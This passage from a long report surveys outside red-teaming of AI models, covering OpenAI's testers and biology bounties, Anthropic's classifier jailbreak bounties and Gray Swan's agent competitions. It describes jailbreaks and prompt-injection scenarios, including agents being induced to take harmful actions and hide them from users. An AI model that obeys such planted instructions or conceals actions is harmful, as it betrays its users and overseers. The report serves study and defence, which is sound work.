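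Ahmad and colleagues consider these forms of access enough to judge the risks of a launch, although they accept that other research may need more. The tests of ChatGPT agent suggest that deeper access is also useful before a launch. According to OpenAI, Britain's AI Security Institute could read the automated monitors' reasoning and the policy they applied. Over four rounds of testing, which began on an earlier model, its staff found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the agent. OpenAI acknowledges that this inside information made the flaws easier to find than they would be for a malicious user. That is a good reason to give it to testers, but it also means that the count doesn't show how many flaws an ordinary attacker would find.

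### Open-ended instructions and set targets

When OpenAI wants to discover new risks, it often gives testers open-ended instructions. Specific targets make more sense once it has a threat model and wants to know whether a safeguard works. Ahmad and colleagues find outside testers especially valuable when a model can do something new, such as speak or run code, and nobody yet has enough experience to design a good benchmark.

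The interface can affect whether testers explore freely or follow set tasks. A chat window like ChatGPT's encourages them to explore. A form that shows several answers side by side and asks fixed questions about each one produces more structured data, but it leads testers through particular tasks. Access through code lets technically skilled testers send many requests automatically. OpenAI usually asks testers for the conversation, the type of problem, a risk rating and the reason for the rating.

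In open-ended testing of GPT-4o, a 2024 model that could hold spoken conversations, red teamers found that it sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice instead of answering in its preset one. If OpenAI had only asked them to look for hate speech or bad medical advice, they might have dismissed this as an amusing glitch, since the words could be harmless.

OpenAI then had to decide what was wrong with the model copying a user's voice. Voice copying could help with fraud or impersonation, and even users who weren't worried about that would probably dislike hearing a travel assistant reply in their own voice. Ahmad and colleagues say the assistant should keep to its preset reference voice. This gave OpenAI a behaviour it could measure, and it built safeguards and an evaluation that detects departures from that voice. OpenAI also used the testers' recordings, which contained many voices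 and accents, to check whether the model performed as well, and refused as reliably, for different speakers.

This kind of evaluation helps because people are poor at measuring rare failures. Suppose the model copies the user's voice in one conversation out of a thousand. A hundred testers who hold 50 conversations each will almost certainly come across it, but they will have only a rough idea of how often it happens. Developers need the testers' reports to know which failure to look for, but they can then use a program to run 100,000 recorded conversations on every new version and count how often it occurs.

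OpenAI tested DALL-E 3 in a similar way on a larger scale. After open-ended testing exposed gaps in the safeguards on misleading images, sexual content and self-harm, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the testers' own. DALL-E 3 receives its requests from a language model, so OpenAI used another GPT-4 program to check that this model had refused each prohibited request or rewritten it acceptably before any image was generated.

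Many campaigns let testers choose what to try but also ask them fixed questions. For GPT-5, OpenAI recruited 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence, law enforcement and security to see whether the model would help plan violent attacks. They chose their own approaches, and their interface showed unlabelled answers from GPT-5's reasoning model and an older model, o3, for them to rate which was safer. They rated GPT-5 safer in 65.1% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 63.7% to 66.5%). That interval looks narrow for 25 raters, since one person's judgements are likely to resemble each other. But besides new jailbreaks, the design gave OpenAI a comparison of the two models, which a purely open-ended test would not have provided.

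The biologists' prompts also became a test set. OpenAI found that, without the outer safeguards, ChatGPT agent answered them safely 87.9% of the time, compared with 77.9% for an earlier model, o4-mini. Such sets become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's older standard test of prohibited content had by then become so easy for its models that the company planned to stop publishing the results. A high score also covers only the attacks in the set, so OpenAI still needs people to look for others.

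### Limits that OpenAI admits

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses of outside testing. A model may change after the test, so an old finding may no longer apply or a new risk may go unexamined. Testing takes a lot of time and money, which smaller organisations may not have. Attackers could use a new jailbreak that testers find, which is why OpenAI tightly controls access and information. Testers may also suffer from the material they have to produce and read.

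Early access may also give testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business. OpenAI's call asked for people without conflicts of interest, but a strict rule would exclude some of the most useful testers. The best person to judge a model's chemistry, for example, may well be a chemist who would like to build a company on it. OpenAI could instead require testers to declare their interests and publish a summary, which would at least let others judge the conflicts.

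Testers also need more expertise as models improve. Almost anyone could tell that an early image generator had produced something obscene, but it takes a specialist to tell whether a protocol for growing a virus would work. Ahmad and colleagues hope that automated methods will free human testers for the most valuable work. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) reported that automated attackers tended to repeat known tricks or invent new ones that failed, and introduced a training method that rewarded them for attacks that were both different and successful. The announcement lists fewer limitations than Ahmad and colleagues do, leaving out the cost, the harm to testers and the advantage of early access.

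The paper ends by calling for outsiders to set risk thresholds and for a way to hold developers accountable for the risks testers find. OpenAI's own campaign on ChatGPT agent did not meet that standard, because OpenAI set the threshold, reviewed the 16 submissions above it and decided which were acceptable. Its decisions may all have been correct, but the testers had signed away the right to publicly dispute them.

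### The biology bounties

Since July 2025, OpenAI has also offered outsiders bounties for universal jailbreaks related to biological weapons. These bounties cover released models, unlike the biologists' pre-launch test. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person who found a single prompt that made ChatGPT agent answer ten prohibited questions on biology and chemistry. The first team to get all ten answers with several prompts would receive $10,000, and OpenAI might pay smaller sums for partial success. OpenAI invited testers it already trusted and let others apply with a short record of their work and a 150-word plan. Everyone it accepted had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers, their findings and all communications.

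In September, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered the same rewards but also required that the prompt not trigger moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) opened in April with five questions instead of ten and no $10,000 prize. It covered GPT-5.5 only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a permanent private programme, separate from its bounties for other safety flaws and for ordinary security flaws. It doubled the top reward to $50,000 for GPT-5.5 and the newer GPT-5.6, and ended testing of GPT-5.5 on 27 July.

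The number of questions makes a large difference to the tester. If a prompt works on each question 80% of the time, and each attempt is independent, it has about a 33% chance of getting through five questions in a row and an 11% chance of getting through ten. A jailbreak that failed on one question out of ten would still worry OpenAI, but under the 2025 terms its finder might receive nothing.

A bounty can also alert OpenAI to failures that its own monitoring has missed. OpenAI says a dedicated team receives jailbreaks from the bounty, social media and ordinary traffic. The team checks that each attack is reproducible and that the automated systems missed it, then updates the safeguards and evaluations. It may sometimes need to retrain the model.

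The announcements of these bounties contain no results, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any elsewhere, so it is unclear how many people have taken part or whether anyone has won the main prize. The higher reward in 2026 could mean that nobody had succeeded, that somebody had, or that good testers were going elsewhere. A winner would have to keep the details secret, so for now the bounties are better evidence of how OpenAI runs a private programme than of how safe its models are.

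### Testers' labour and the Sora protest

Some critics object less to what companies learn from outside testers than to how companies treat those testers. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) compares red teaming with content moderation, the work of removing violent or abusive posts from social media. Platforms treated moderation as an afterthought, contracted out much of it and were slow to notice how it affected the workers. The four writers, who work at Microsoft Research, fear that AI companies will repeat the mistake. They say partnerships with outside experts may offer "clout, API credits, job opportunities, or bragging rights" instead of money. When the work goes to contractors abroad, it also becomes harder to trace and to protect by law.

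The complaint about pay doesn't fit the Red Teaming Network well, because OpenAI promised to pay members for project work. But OpenAI hasn't published a rate, so outsiders can't judge whether the pay is fair. The concern about contractors fits better, because OpenAI's experiment with novices relied on people supplied by a vendor. OpenAI's account describes their scientific backgrounds but not their pay or working conditions.

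Gillespie and colleagues are most concerned about psychological harm. A red teamer may have to think like a harasser or a trafficker for hours, and success means seeing something worse than before. They warn of moral injury, the distress that can follow when people act against their own moral code. The evidence is still thin, since their essay reports no new empirical study and much of what they cite concerns content moderators, who may look at such material all day for years. A network member who works ten hours a year faces a much smaller risk than these moderators do, but a vendor's professional testers may not. Ahmad and colleagues accept that the danger is real and recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. Gillespie and colleagues add that contact with others in the same job is among the best protections. The network allows some of this contact, although members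 can't tell each other much about a confidential project.

A dispute over unpaid testing became public in November 2024. OpenAI had given several hundred artists early access to Sora, its video generator. A group of them put a tool on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that let anyone make videos using their access. In an open letter, they wrote that OpenAI had invited them to be early testers, red teamers and creative partners, but was using them for free bug testing, feedback and publicity. A few artists, chosen through a competition, would have their films screened, which the group considered a poor return for the work. They also objected that OpenAI had to approve every video before they could share it. OpenAI suspended access within hours. Its spokesperson replied that taking part was voluntary and that the artists had no obligation to give feedback or use the tool.

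The artists complained mainly about pay and control, whereas that reply would answer a charge of coercion. People can volunteer freely and still decide later that the terms were bad. However, an artist who tries a free tool whenever she likes is not obviously doing a job, and most software beta testers work on the same basis. OpenAI had apparently offered one group the roles of testing the product, attacking it and helping to promote it, and people expect different things from each. The Red Teaming Network is clearer, since a member who accepts a project knows that the hours are work and that OpenAI has promised to pay for them.

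## Anthropic's invitation-only bounty for its safety classifiers

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has run a bounty similar to OpenAI's biology bounties through HackerOne since 2024. OpenAI has published no results from its bounties, but Anthropic has published how many people took part, roughly how long they worked and how often they succeeded. The task is much narrower than most of the testing OpenAI's experts do. Participants receive a list of questions that Claude should refuse and are paid for finding a single method that gets it to answer them.

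### The classifiers and the choice of target

The bounty tests Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen users' requests and Claude's answers and block material that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content. The rules in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), for example, allow Claude to give a recipe for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model writes many examples of permitted and forbidden requests and answers, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. In the first version, one classifier checked the request and another checked the answer as it appeared, so the second could stop Claude mid-sentence.

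*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), the paper on this first version, explains why Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks. Its main concern is someone without scientific training who wants to make a weapon. Such a person needs detailed help with many steps and can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one. If the work has ten steps and a jailbreak has a 60% chance of getting a good answer on each, the chance of good answers on all ten is only about 0.6%. This assumes the steps are independent and the person can't look up the missing ones in a textbook, so a partial jailbreak is probably more useful than the figure suggests.

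In *Constitutional Classifiers*, a blog post about the paper, Willison (2025) was disappointed with this target because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Anthropic paid for and reported partial successes, so his objection applies more to the headline result than to the bounty.

### Questions, rubric, access and pay

Anthropic gives every tester the same questions, ten in the first round and eight in later ones. This avoids most of the long arguments that testers and triagers could otherwise have about whether a jailbreak was universal. In the first round, more than 30 reports got a passing answer to the easiest question and only four to the hardest, so the same classifiers would have looked much weaker if all ten questions had been easy.

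To grade the answers, Anthropic first collects replies to each question from a model without safeguards. A language model makes a rubric from the details that recur in these replies, and another model counts how many of those details a tester's answer contains. An answer passes if it scores at least half the average score of the replies from the model without safeguards. On one 12-point rubric, that average was 9.2, so five points were enough.

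This standard is generous. If the forbidden question were how to bake a sponge cake, an answer could pass by listing the ingredients without mentioning the oven. Sharma and colleagues found that many high-scoring answers had this kind of defect, and concluded that testers had mostly exploited the rubric instead of defeating the classifiers. Anthropic had an interest in downplaying these answers, but the paper prints redacted samples, so readers can partly judge for themselves.

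Anthropic at first gave testers credits for its ordinary developer interface. It later switched to a free test version of the model, partly to save them trouble and partly to prevent misuse. Some people may have joined mainly for the free access. For later rounds, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counts attempts only from users who had more than 5% of their requests blocked. Someone seriously trying to get weapons information out of Claude should be blocked at least that often.

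Payment rises with the number of questions answered, so a tester who has answers to six questions has a reason to report them. In the later rounds, Anthropic raised the rewards for universal jailbreaks and lowered them for narrower ones. It also added a 5% bonus for each answer with at least three-quarters of the detail an unguarded model would give. These changes encourage testers to look for the failure Anthropic fears most, but give them less reason to report narrow flaws.

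### The first bounty

Anthropic announced the first round in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* in August 2024. It already had a private bounty for its released models, and the new one covered safeguards that it had not yet released. About 800 people applied. Claude 3 Opus, an earlier model, scored their written answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics. Anthropic invited 405 people. Nearly all of them had scored highly, and most had jailbroken language models before. This screening is light compared with Synack's hacking contest and interview, and applicants can write the expected answer about ethics whether or not they mean it.

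Only 183 of the 405 testers were active, which Sharma and colleagues define as sending at least 15 requests and triggering the classifiers at least three times. Testers had two months and a description of how the system worked. For most of the programme, a tester could submit a report, learn which answers had passed, and try once more. HackerOne's triagers graded the reports with Claude's help. If a report passed on two or more questions, Anthropic's records were used to confirm that the conversation had taken place.

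The testers sent 113 reports, of which 85 were valid and final. None of these had passing answers to all ten questions, but nine had passing answers to more than six. Sharma and colleagues also applied a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as an unguarded model gives. No report met it on more than five questions, and no tester met it on more than six across all their reports. The top reward was $15,000 per report, and Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, nearly all for partial successes.

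The figure of "over 3,000 hours" is an estimate. Sharma and colleagues divided time into short blocks, counted the blocks in which each tester sent a request, and chose a block length to match the hours that 69 testers reported in a survey. Their central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. On that estimate, the average active tester worked about 26 hours and the bounty paid an average of about $20 an hour, though many testers must have earned little or nothing.

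One report did seem to contain answers to all ten questions. Anthropic traced it to a programming error that let through up to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, after the classifier had flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues don't count this as a failure of the classifiers, but an attacker could still have exploited the error, and it was probably one of the most useful things the bounty found.

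The system in this round was also far too strict to release, because it would have refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website. Anthropic then built a version that increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. In an automated test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, this version reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. But few people outside the company had tried to break it.

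### The open demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could try to get past the classifiers on a public website. The challenge had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Its chart also shows 339 people passing the first level, so the count probably leaves out anyone who failed it.

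On the third day, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first team to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four teams did in the last two. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, one team used a universal jailbreak, another used a borderline one, and two combined several jailbreaks. Anthropic paid the four teams $55,000 in total, including two that had not won an advertised prize.

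Participants in the open demonstration found what the vetted testers had missed, but Anthropic had changed much more than the admission rules. The demonstration probably used the newer, less restrictive classifiers. It had eight questions, all from one field, instead of ten. An automatic grader told participants immediately whether an answer had passed, whereas the first group had to submit a report and got one retry. Anthropic points out that this instant feedback made the task easier than a real attack, since a criminal could check an answer only by trying to follow it. The prizes also worked differently, and the paper on the first round was public. The shorter time limit, however, made the demonstration harder.

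Chance also matters, because a random draw of 183 of the demonstration's 339 participants would have missed the one entrant with a clearly universal jailbreak about 46% of the time. None of Anthropic's published rounds measures the effect of vetting, which would require giving a vetted group and an open group the same classifiers, questions, grader, time and pay, preferably more than once.

### Private rounds from May 2025

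In May 2025, Anthropic made the bounty invitation-only again and raised the top reward to $25,000 (Anthropic, 2025). Until 18 May, people from the first round and new applicants attacked unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic said it kept the round private so it could give timely feedback, the same reason it gave in 2024. It therefore limited numbers at least partly because of staff time. When the round ended, Anthropic moved the participants to a new private programme for Claude Opus 4.

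Cunningham and colleagues report results for four classifier systems. They call an attack a "high-risk" flaw if it gets passing answers to more than five of the eight questions. The last column shows how many attacks worked on all eight.

| Classifier system | Model protected | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
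| One classifier that reads both together | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The first row probably includes the May 2025 round, since the model is the same, but the paper gives no dates for its rounds. The people who found the four universal jailbreaks in that row reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. In its January 2026 summary of the research, Anthropic mentions only one universal jailbreak of its earlier classifiers, presumably the one from the public demonstration. Anyone who read only the summary would think the earlier classifiers held up better than they did.

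The zero in the third row also needs qualification. Cunningham and colleagues say that no jailbreak got this system to answer every question in detail similar to an unguarded model's, which may be a stricter test than the half-detail standard they used for the other rows. They add in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools. They don't say who these experts were or how long they took. The bounty missed flaws that these experts found, perhaps because the experts had more skill, better tools or more patience than the bounty's testers.

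Between the first two systems and the last two, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers the old questions and rubrics to practise on, and raised the top reward to $35,000. Testers in the later rounds may therefore have been better prepared, or less interested in narrow jailbreaks, so the falling counts measure the classifiers only roughly.

The bounty produced data as well as reports. Cunningham and colleagues compared classifier designs on about 7,000 of the testers' exchanges, all from people whose work had not gone into training. This let Anthropic test each design on real attacks without running a new bounty every time.

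### What hours without a success can show

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system without finding a universal jailbreak. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate of one every *T* hours, the chance of finding none in *N* hours is e^(−*N*/*T*). For 1,736 hours, that chance falls to 5% when *T* is about 580. The result is therefore good evidence that similar testers would not break the system every 100 hours on average, but it is quite consistent with a break every 1,000 hours. One person working full time would reach 1,000 hours in about six months.

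The result is also weak evidence that the production system resists universal jailbreaks better than the oldest system did. Testers found four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts on the oldest system. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 1.1, with about a 32% chance of finding none. The count of high-risk flaws is slightly stronger evidence of improvement. At the old rate, testers would have found about 3.7 on average, but they found one. The chance of finding one or none at that rate is about 12%. These calculations treat attempts as independent, although a tester often sends hundreds of variations on one idea.

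Hours of testing also differ in value, since a hundred people who each spend a day trying well-known tricks may learn less than one person who spends a month studying how the classifiers react. In the demonstration, nobody passed all the levels in the first five days, then four entrants did in the next two. That looks more like people building on what they had learned than getting lucky at a steady rate, though the prizes may also have attracted better testers or made people try harder.

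A bounty can also miss a jailbreak if the tester who finds it doesn't report it. The tester might value it at more than $35,000 or dislike the terms. But the participants had advantages that most attackers lack, including a description of the defences in the first round and feedback on their answers. If people with that help fail for 1,700 hours, the classifiers have probably made universal jailbreaks hard to find. One could still exist, though, and someone could later invent a method that defeats the classifiers.

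### The standing programme and Fable 5

The bounty is now permanent and pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed answers to a set of questions about biological threats, according to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (16 March 2026). People can apply at any time. Those accepted receive a free test version with the same model and classifiers as Anthropic's most advanced public system, which they may use only for authorised testing. Anthropic alone decides whether a jailbreak qualifies. It occasionally adds a targeted programme for classifiers it has not launched, and it also uses the bounty to check whether its monitoring detects attacks.

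In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model skilled enough at hacking to need separate classifiers against cyberattacks. SC Media reports that a public bounty on the model involved about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours. Testers found no universal jailbreak, but found two that worked on specific tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) concluded from this and other tests that breaking the cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic also said that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and other outside testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

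Within days, a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed the safeguards, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, accepted that the restriction had failed. Anthropic disagreed, and Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that the company said some of the published outputs had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information from public sources. Neither account settles the matter, because Anthropic was judging its own product and Schneier's short post does not analyze the outputs.

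Willison's objection is stronger for hacking than for weapons. Someone building a weapon needs help with a long series of steps, but a criminal may need only one working attack to break into a hospital's network. The two task-specific jailbreaks could therefore matter a great deal, depending on the tasks.

Anthropic seems to have taken this into account in a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, which Quartz reports it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Universality, meaning how many tasks a jailbreak works on, is now one of four criteria, along with how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how easily someone could turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could find it. Anthropic also opened a separate HackerOne programme for possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had found no evidence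 of a critical jailbreak, the highest grade on the scale, for the newer Fable 5.1, though there could still be less severe ones.

### What testers may not disclose

Everyone in the standing programme signs a non-disclosure agreement. Participants may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They need permission to reveal any jailbreak they find, even after Anthropic has fixed it. The questions, the classifiers, the models under test and the names of other participants are also confidential. Anthropic may use, store and publish whatever testers submit, indefinitely and with no further obligation to them.

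The main objection is that these terms keep findings from people who could use them. If a tester finds a jailbreak that also works on another company's model, she can't warn that company unless Anthropic agrees. This could leave a known flaw unfixed for months, as happened when Google released models with a weakness that OpenAI had already patched. The public also has to rely on Anthropic's account of how serious the findings were. A tester who thinks the company has underrated her report has no right to publish it, and she can't show the work to her next employer.

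There are still good reasons for secrecy. A working universal jailbreak in this programme would, by design, help people get information about biological weapons. Publishing it could do harm before Anthropic has a fix, and even a fixed jailbreak might work again after a small change. The questions also need protection, because a developer could train its classifiers to block a known list and get a good result that means little. Anthropic's draft severity scale reflects the risk of disclosure by giving a technique that is already public the highest score for discoverability, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero.

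Critics could quote the document that sets out this scale, in which Anthropic endorses the security community's long-standing view that responsible public disclosure of software flaws helps defenders more than attackers. The comparison with jailbreaks is imperfect, because thousands of organisations may need to install a software patch, whereas only a few companies can repair the leading AI models. This weakens the case for disclosing jailbreaks publicly, but it makes private disclosure to those companies fairly easy.

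Anthropic releases some of what it learns. Cunningham and colleagues name the two broad kinds of attack that beat the older classifiers and measure how much each of two such attacks reduces the model's ability to answer hard science questions. Other developers can look for the same weaknesses in their own classifiers. Anthropic published the results of the public demonstration within three days of its end and later named the winners.

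However, Anthropic alone decides what to publish about the private programme and when. It could let testers publish the date and severity of each finding while keeping the prompts and questions secret. It could also let them pass the details to other affected developers after a fixed period. Under the current terms, testers need Anthropic's permission to do either.

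## Gray Swan's open competitions and private vetted groups

Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, runs open competitions and uses them to recruit for a private network of vetted testers. Two professors at Carnegie Mellon University, Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter, founded it in 2023. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, a profile in Forbes' Bosnian edition. Two research papers give detailed figures on the open competitions. Gray Swan doesn't appear to have published anything comparable about its private tests, so outsiders know its testers mostly through the competitions.

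### Two arenas and the path between them

Anyone can register for Gray Swan's public Arena and compete for cash by making AI models break their rules. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the models there have their guardrails on. Gray Swan also runs private arenas for AI developers, where vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes attack models without guardrails. Keeping the two separate makes sense because a model without guardrails may give dangerous help to anyone who asks, without their having to defeat it first.

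Companies that use AI in their own products can also buy private tests. Gray Swan says in *The Red Team Your AI Hasn't Faced Yet* that it hand-picks top Arena performers to attack the customer's system, with a threat model and rules of engagement written for that system. *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, also from Gray Swan, says developers receive reproducible transcripts, severity judgements and raw data on the attempts. The raw data should let a customer calculate the success rate per attempt, a figure missing from HackerOne's accounts of the Snap tests.

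In June 2025, Gray Swan (2025) said it had already hired more than ten contractors and several full-time employees from among Arena participants, and was about to start weekly practice challenges. These challenges help people build a record that gets them hired for security work, according to Gray Swan's *Proving Ground*. The version of the Arena that opened in October 2026 adds beginners' challenges, training certificates and invitations for top performers to join real engagements.

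A leaderboard is probably a better measure of skill than Anthropic's written applications or Synack's hacking contest, because Gray Swan can look at hundreds of attacks by the same person before offering any work. Gray Swan can also find people a recruiter would overlook. Fredrikson told Kahn that the best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne.

But private work takes more than the skill a leaderboard measures. Gray Swan can't tell from a high ranking who someone is or whether they can keep a secret, so it still has to vet them. A high ranking is also little evidence of scientific knowledge. Gray Swan describes its private testers as "subject-matter experts", but someone who got a simulated pharmacy assistant to overcharge for insulin has not shown that they could judge an unguarded model's answers about pathogens.

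### The spring 2025 competition

Gray Swan's biggest competition to that point ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 60,000 succeeded. Each scenario gave an agent a job, some simulated tools and a set of rules, and participants tried to make it break a particular rule. In one, the agent acted as a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records and had to keep each patient's records from the others. In some scenarios participants talked to the agent directly, and in others they could only plant text in something it would read. Code names hid the models' identities.

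Dividing the 62,000 successes by the 1.8 million attempts gives an overall success rate of about 3.5%. Gray Swan (2025) published rates for each model, which ranged from 1.47% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode to 6.49% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Seven of the 22 models remained anonymous at their developers' request, so a buyer can't look them up. Zou and colleagues also report an average success rate of 12.7%, with 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for planted text. They must have calculated these figures differently, since 12.7% of 1.8 million attempts would be about 229,000 successes. The large gap between the two kinds of attack may well be real, but 3.5% is the figure to compare with later contests.

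There were too many attacks to judge by hand, so for each scenario Gray Swan used a program that checked the agent's actions, a vote by three language models, or both. If these checks rejected an attack, the participant could appeal to a stronger model a limited number of times a day, and after that to a person at Britain's AI Security Institute. The US AI Safety Institute joined as a second judge on 2 April (Gray Swan, 2025), four days before the contest ended.

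Some participants fooled the judges without meeting the scenario's requirements. One scenario required a long answer in French from an agent that was not allowed to use the language, and a participant got credit by having the agent repeat "week-end" 100 times. In another, the agent had to overcharge for insulin knowing this was wrong. One participant misled the agent about the product's strength so that the high price seemed fair, and the automatic judges still accepted the sale.

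The appeals system could correct only wrongly rejected attacks, because nobody had a reason to appeal against an undeserved success. Zou and colleagues found the false successes by reading a subset of submissions, but they give no error rate, so it is hard to say how much they inflate the total. They used a stricter automatic judge when they picked 4,700 attacks for a permanent benchmark, but some errors still got through. According to *Gray Swan*, a third-party page of notes about Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, Gray Swan and Anthropic later had to correct the benchmark's grading.

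### Prizes and the people who won them

Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* sets out how its $171,800 prize pool was to be divided. Half, $86,000, was for the people with the most successes, in the weekly rankings and overall. Another $45,000 was for paying a small share for each success, up to a limit. First-break bounties made up $25,800, with $300 for the first person to break a given model in all of a week's scenarios. The rest was $10,000 for spotting harmless requests that agents wrongly refused and $5,000 for newcomers, with $100 for each of the first 50 to succeed.

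A participant could score only once for each combination of model and scenario. This rewarded people for trying one good attack on many combinations, but gave them no reason to look for a second way to break the same one, which the developer would also want to know about. Gray Swan carried winnings of less than $100 over to later competitions, so some participants had to wait to be paid. The objections to unpaid testing at OpenAI apply in a milder form to the many participants who earned nothing.

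Gray Swan awarded cash to 161 people, about 8% of participants. The top ten, who made up about half a percent of participants, received about $53,700, or 31% of the money. They had 8,955 scoring successes, at least 14% of the total. The person in fourth place earned the most, $9,262, while the overall winner earned $7,332.

The top five people on the leaderboard all finished with 924 successes. With 22 models and 44 scenarios, there were at most 968 possible combinations, and two of the models were added late. The five probably tied because they had each succeeded at every combination that counted, which left only speed to separate them. If so, the results could identify a small group of very good testers but could not show which of them would do best against a harder target. That would matter more than finishing order to someone choosing one of them for a month's work on a single product.

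### The competition on planted instructions

In the last quarter of 2025, Gray Swan held a three-week competition on indirect prompt injection, the attack that worries the travel agency. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe 41 scenarios in which a participant could write one piece of text that the agent would read, such as an email, a product review or a code comment. Some agents called tools, some worked on software, and others operated a computer through its screen.

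The attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final message to its user. In one scenario, a user asks whether any urgent e-mail has arrived. The agent marks a message about a contract deadline as read, then gives a cheerful summary that leaves it out. A program usually checked the action, and a language model scored the final message. Requiring concealment makes the test more realistic, since a user who sees that something is wrong can often undo the action.

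The competition drew 464 people, who made about 272,000 attempts to break 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (3.2%). Attempts succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Participants broke every model at least once. The number of scenarios in which each model failed is more informative, because even one success in 10,000 attempts would count as breaking a model. Outside a short pilot round, participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

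Participants found successful attacks against every model at a roughly steady rate throughout the competition, so they had not run out of them when it ended. However, some of the later attacks probably reused earlier ideas.

The work was spread even more unevenly than the prizes had been in the spring. The 50 most active people, about 11% of participants, made roughly 88% of attempts and had roughly 88% of successes. If the same people led on both counts, they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else but made far more attempts, which would mean persistence mattered at least as much as talent.

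A few individuals still contributed attacks that nobody else did. Dziemian and colleagues looked for families of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios. One person wrote every attack in the largest family, which presented the agent's situation as a simulation and worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Three of the next four families also had a single author. A small vetted group could probably have produced most of the competition's successes, but it might easily have left out the person who wrote the most widely useful attack.

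### Why attacks on strong models work on weak ones

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the American institute that had helped judge the spring contest, advised on the analysis of the new data. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* emphasises that attacks that had worked on more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but seldom the other way round.

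The evidence comes from a second experiment that Dziemian and colleagues ran after the competition. They took up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and tried them on all 13 models and two others. Of the 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% worked on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

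Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack strong enough to overcome good safety training exploits something basic about how language models follow instructions, which other models share. The contest's incentives may also partly explain why these attacks work on other models. A participant facing a weak model can stop at the first crude attack that works, because a better one earns nothing extra. Crude attacks fail on a robust model, so the successful attacks collected against it are stronger and should also work on weaker models.

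The sample from Opus 4.5 is small, and participants could adapt an attack that worked on one model to use on another, which would make attacks seem to transfer more easily. But Zou and colleagues found the same pattern in the spring with an earlier set of models, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one competition.

A host with a few very good testers should therefore probably assign them to its most robust model. Any attacks they find can then be tried on the other models, while a week spent on the weakest model may produce a long list of attacks that work only on that model.

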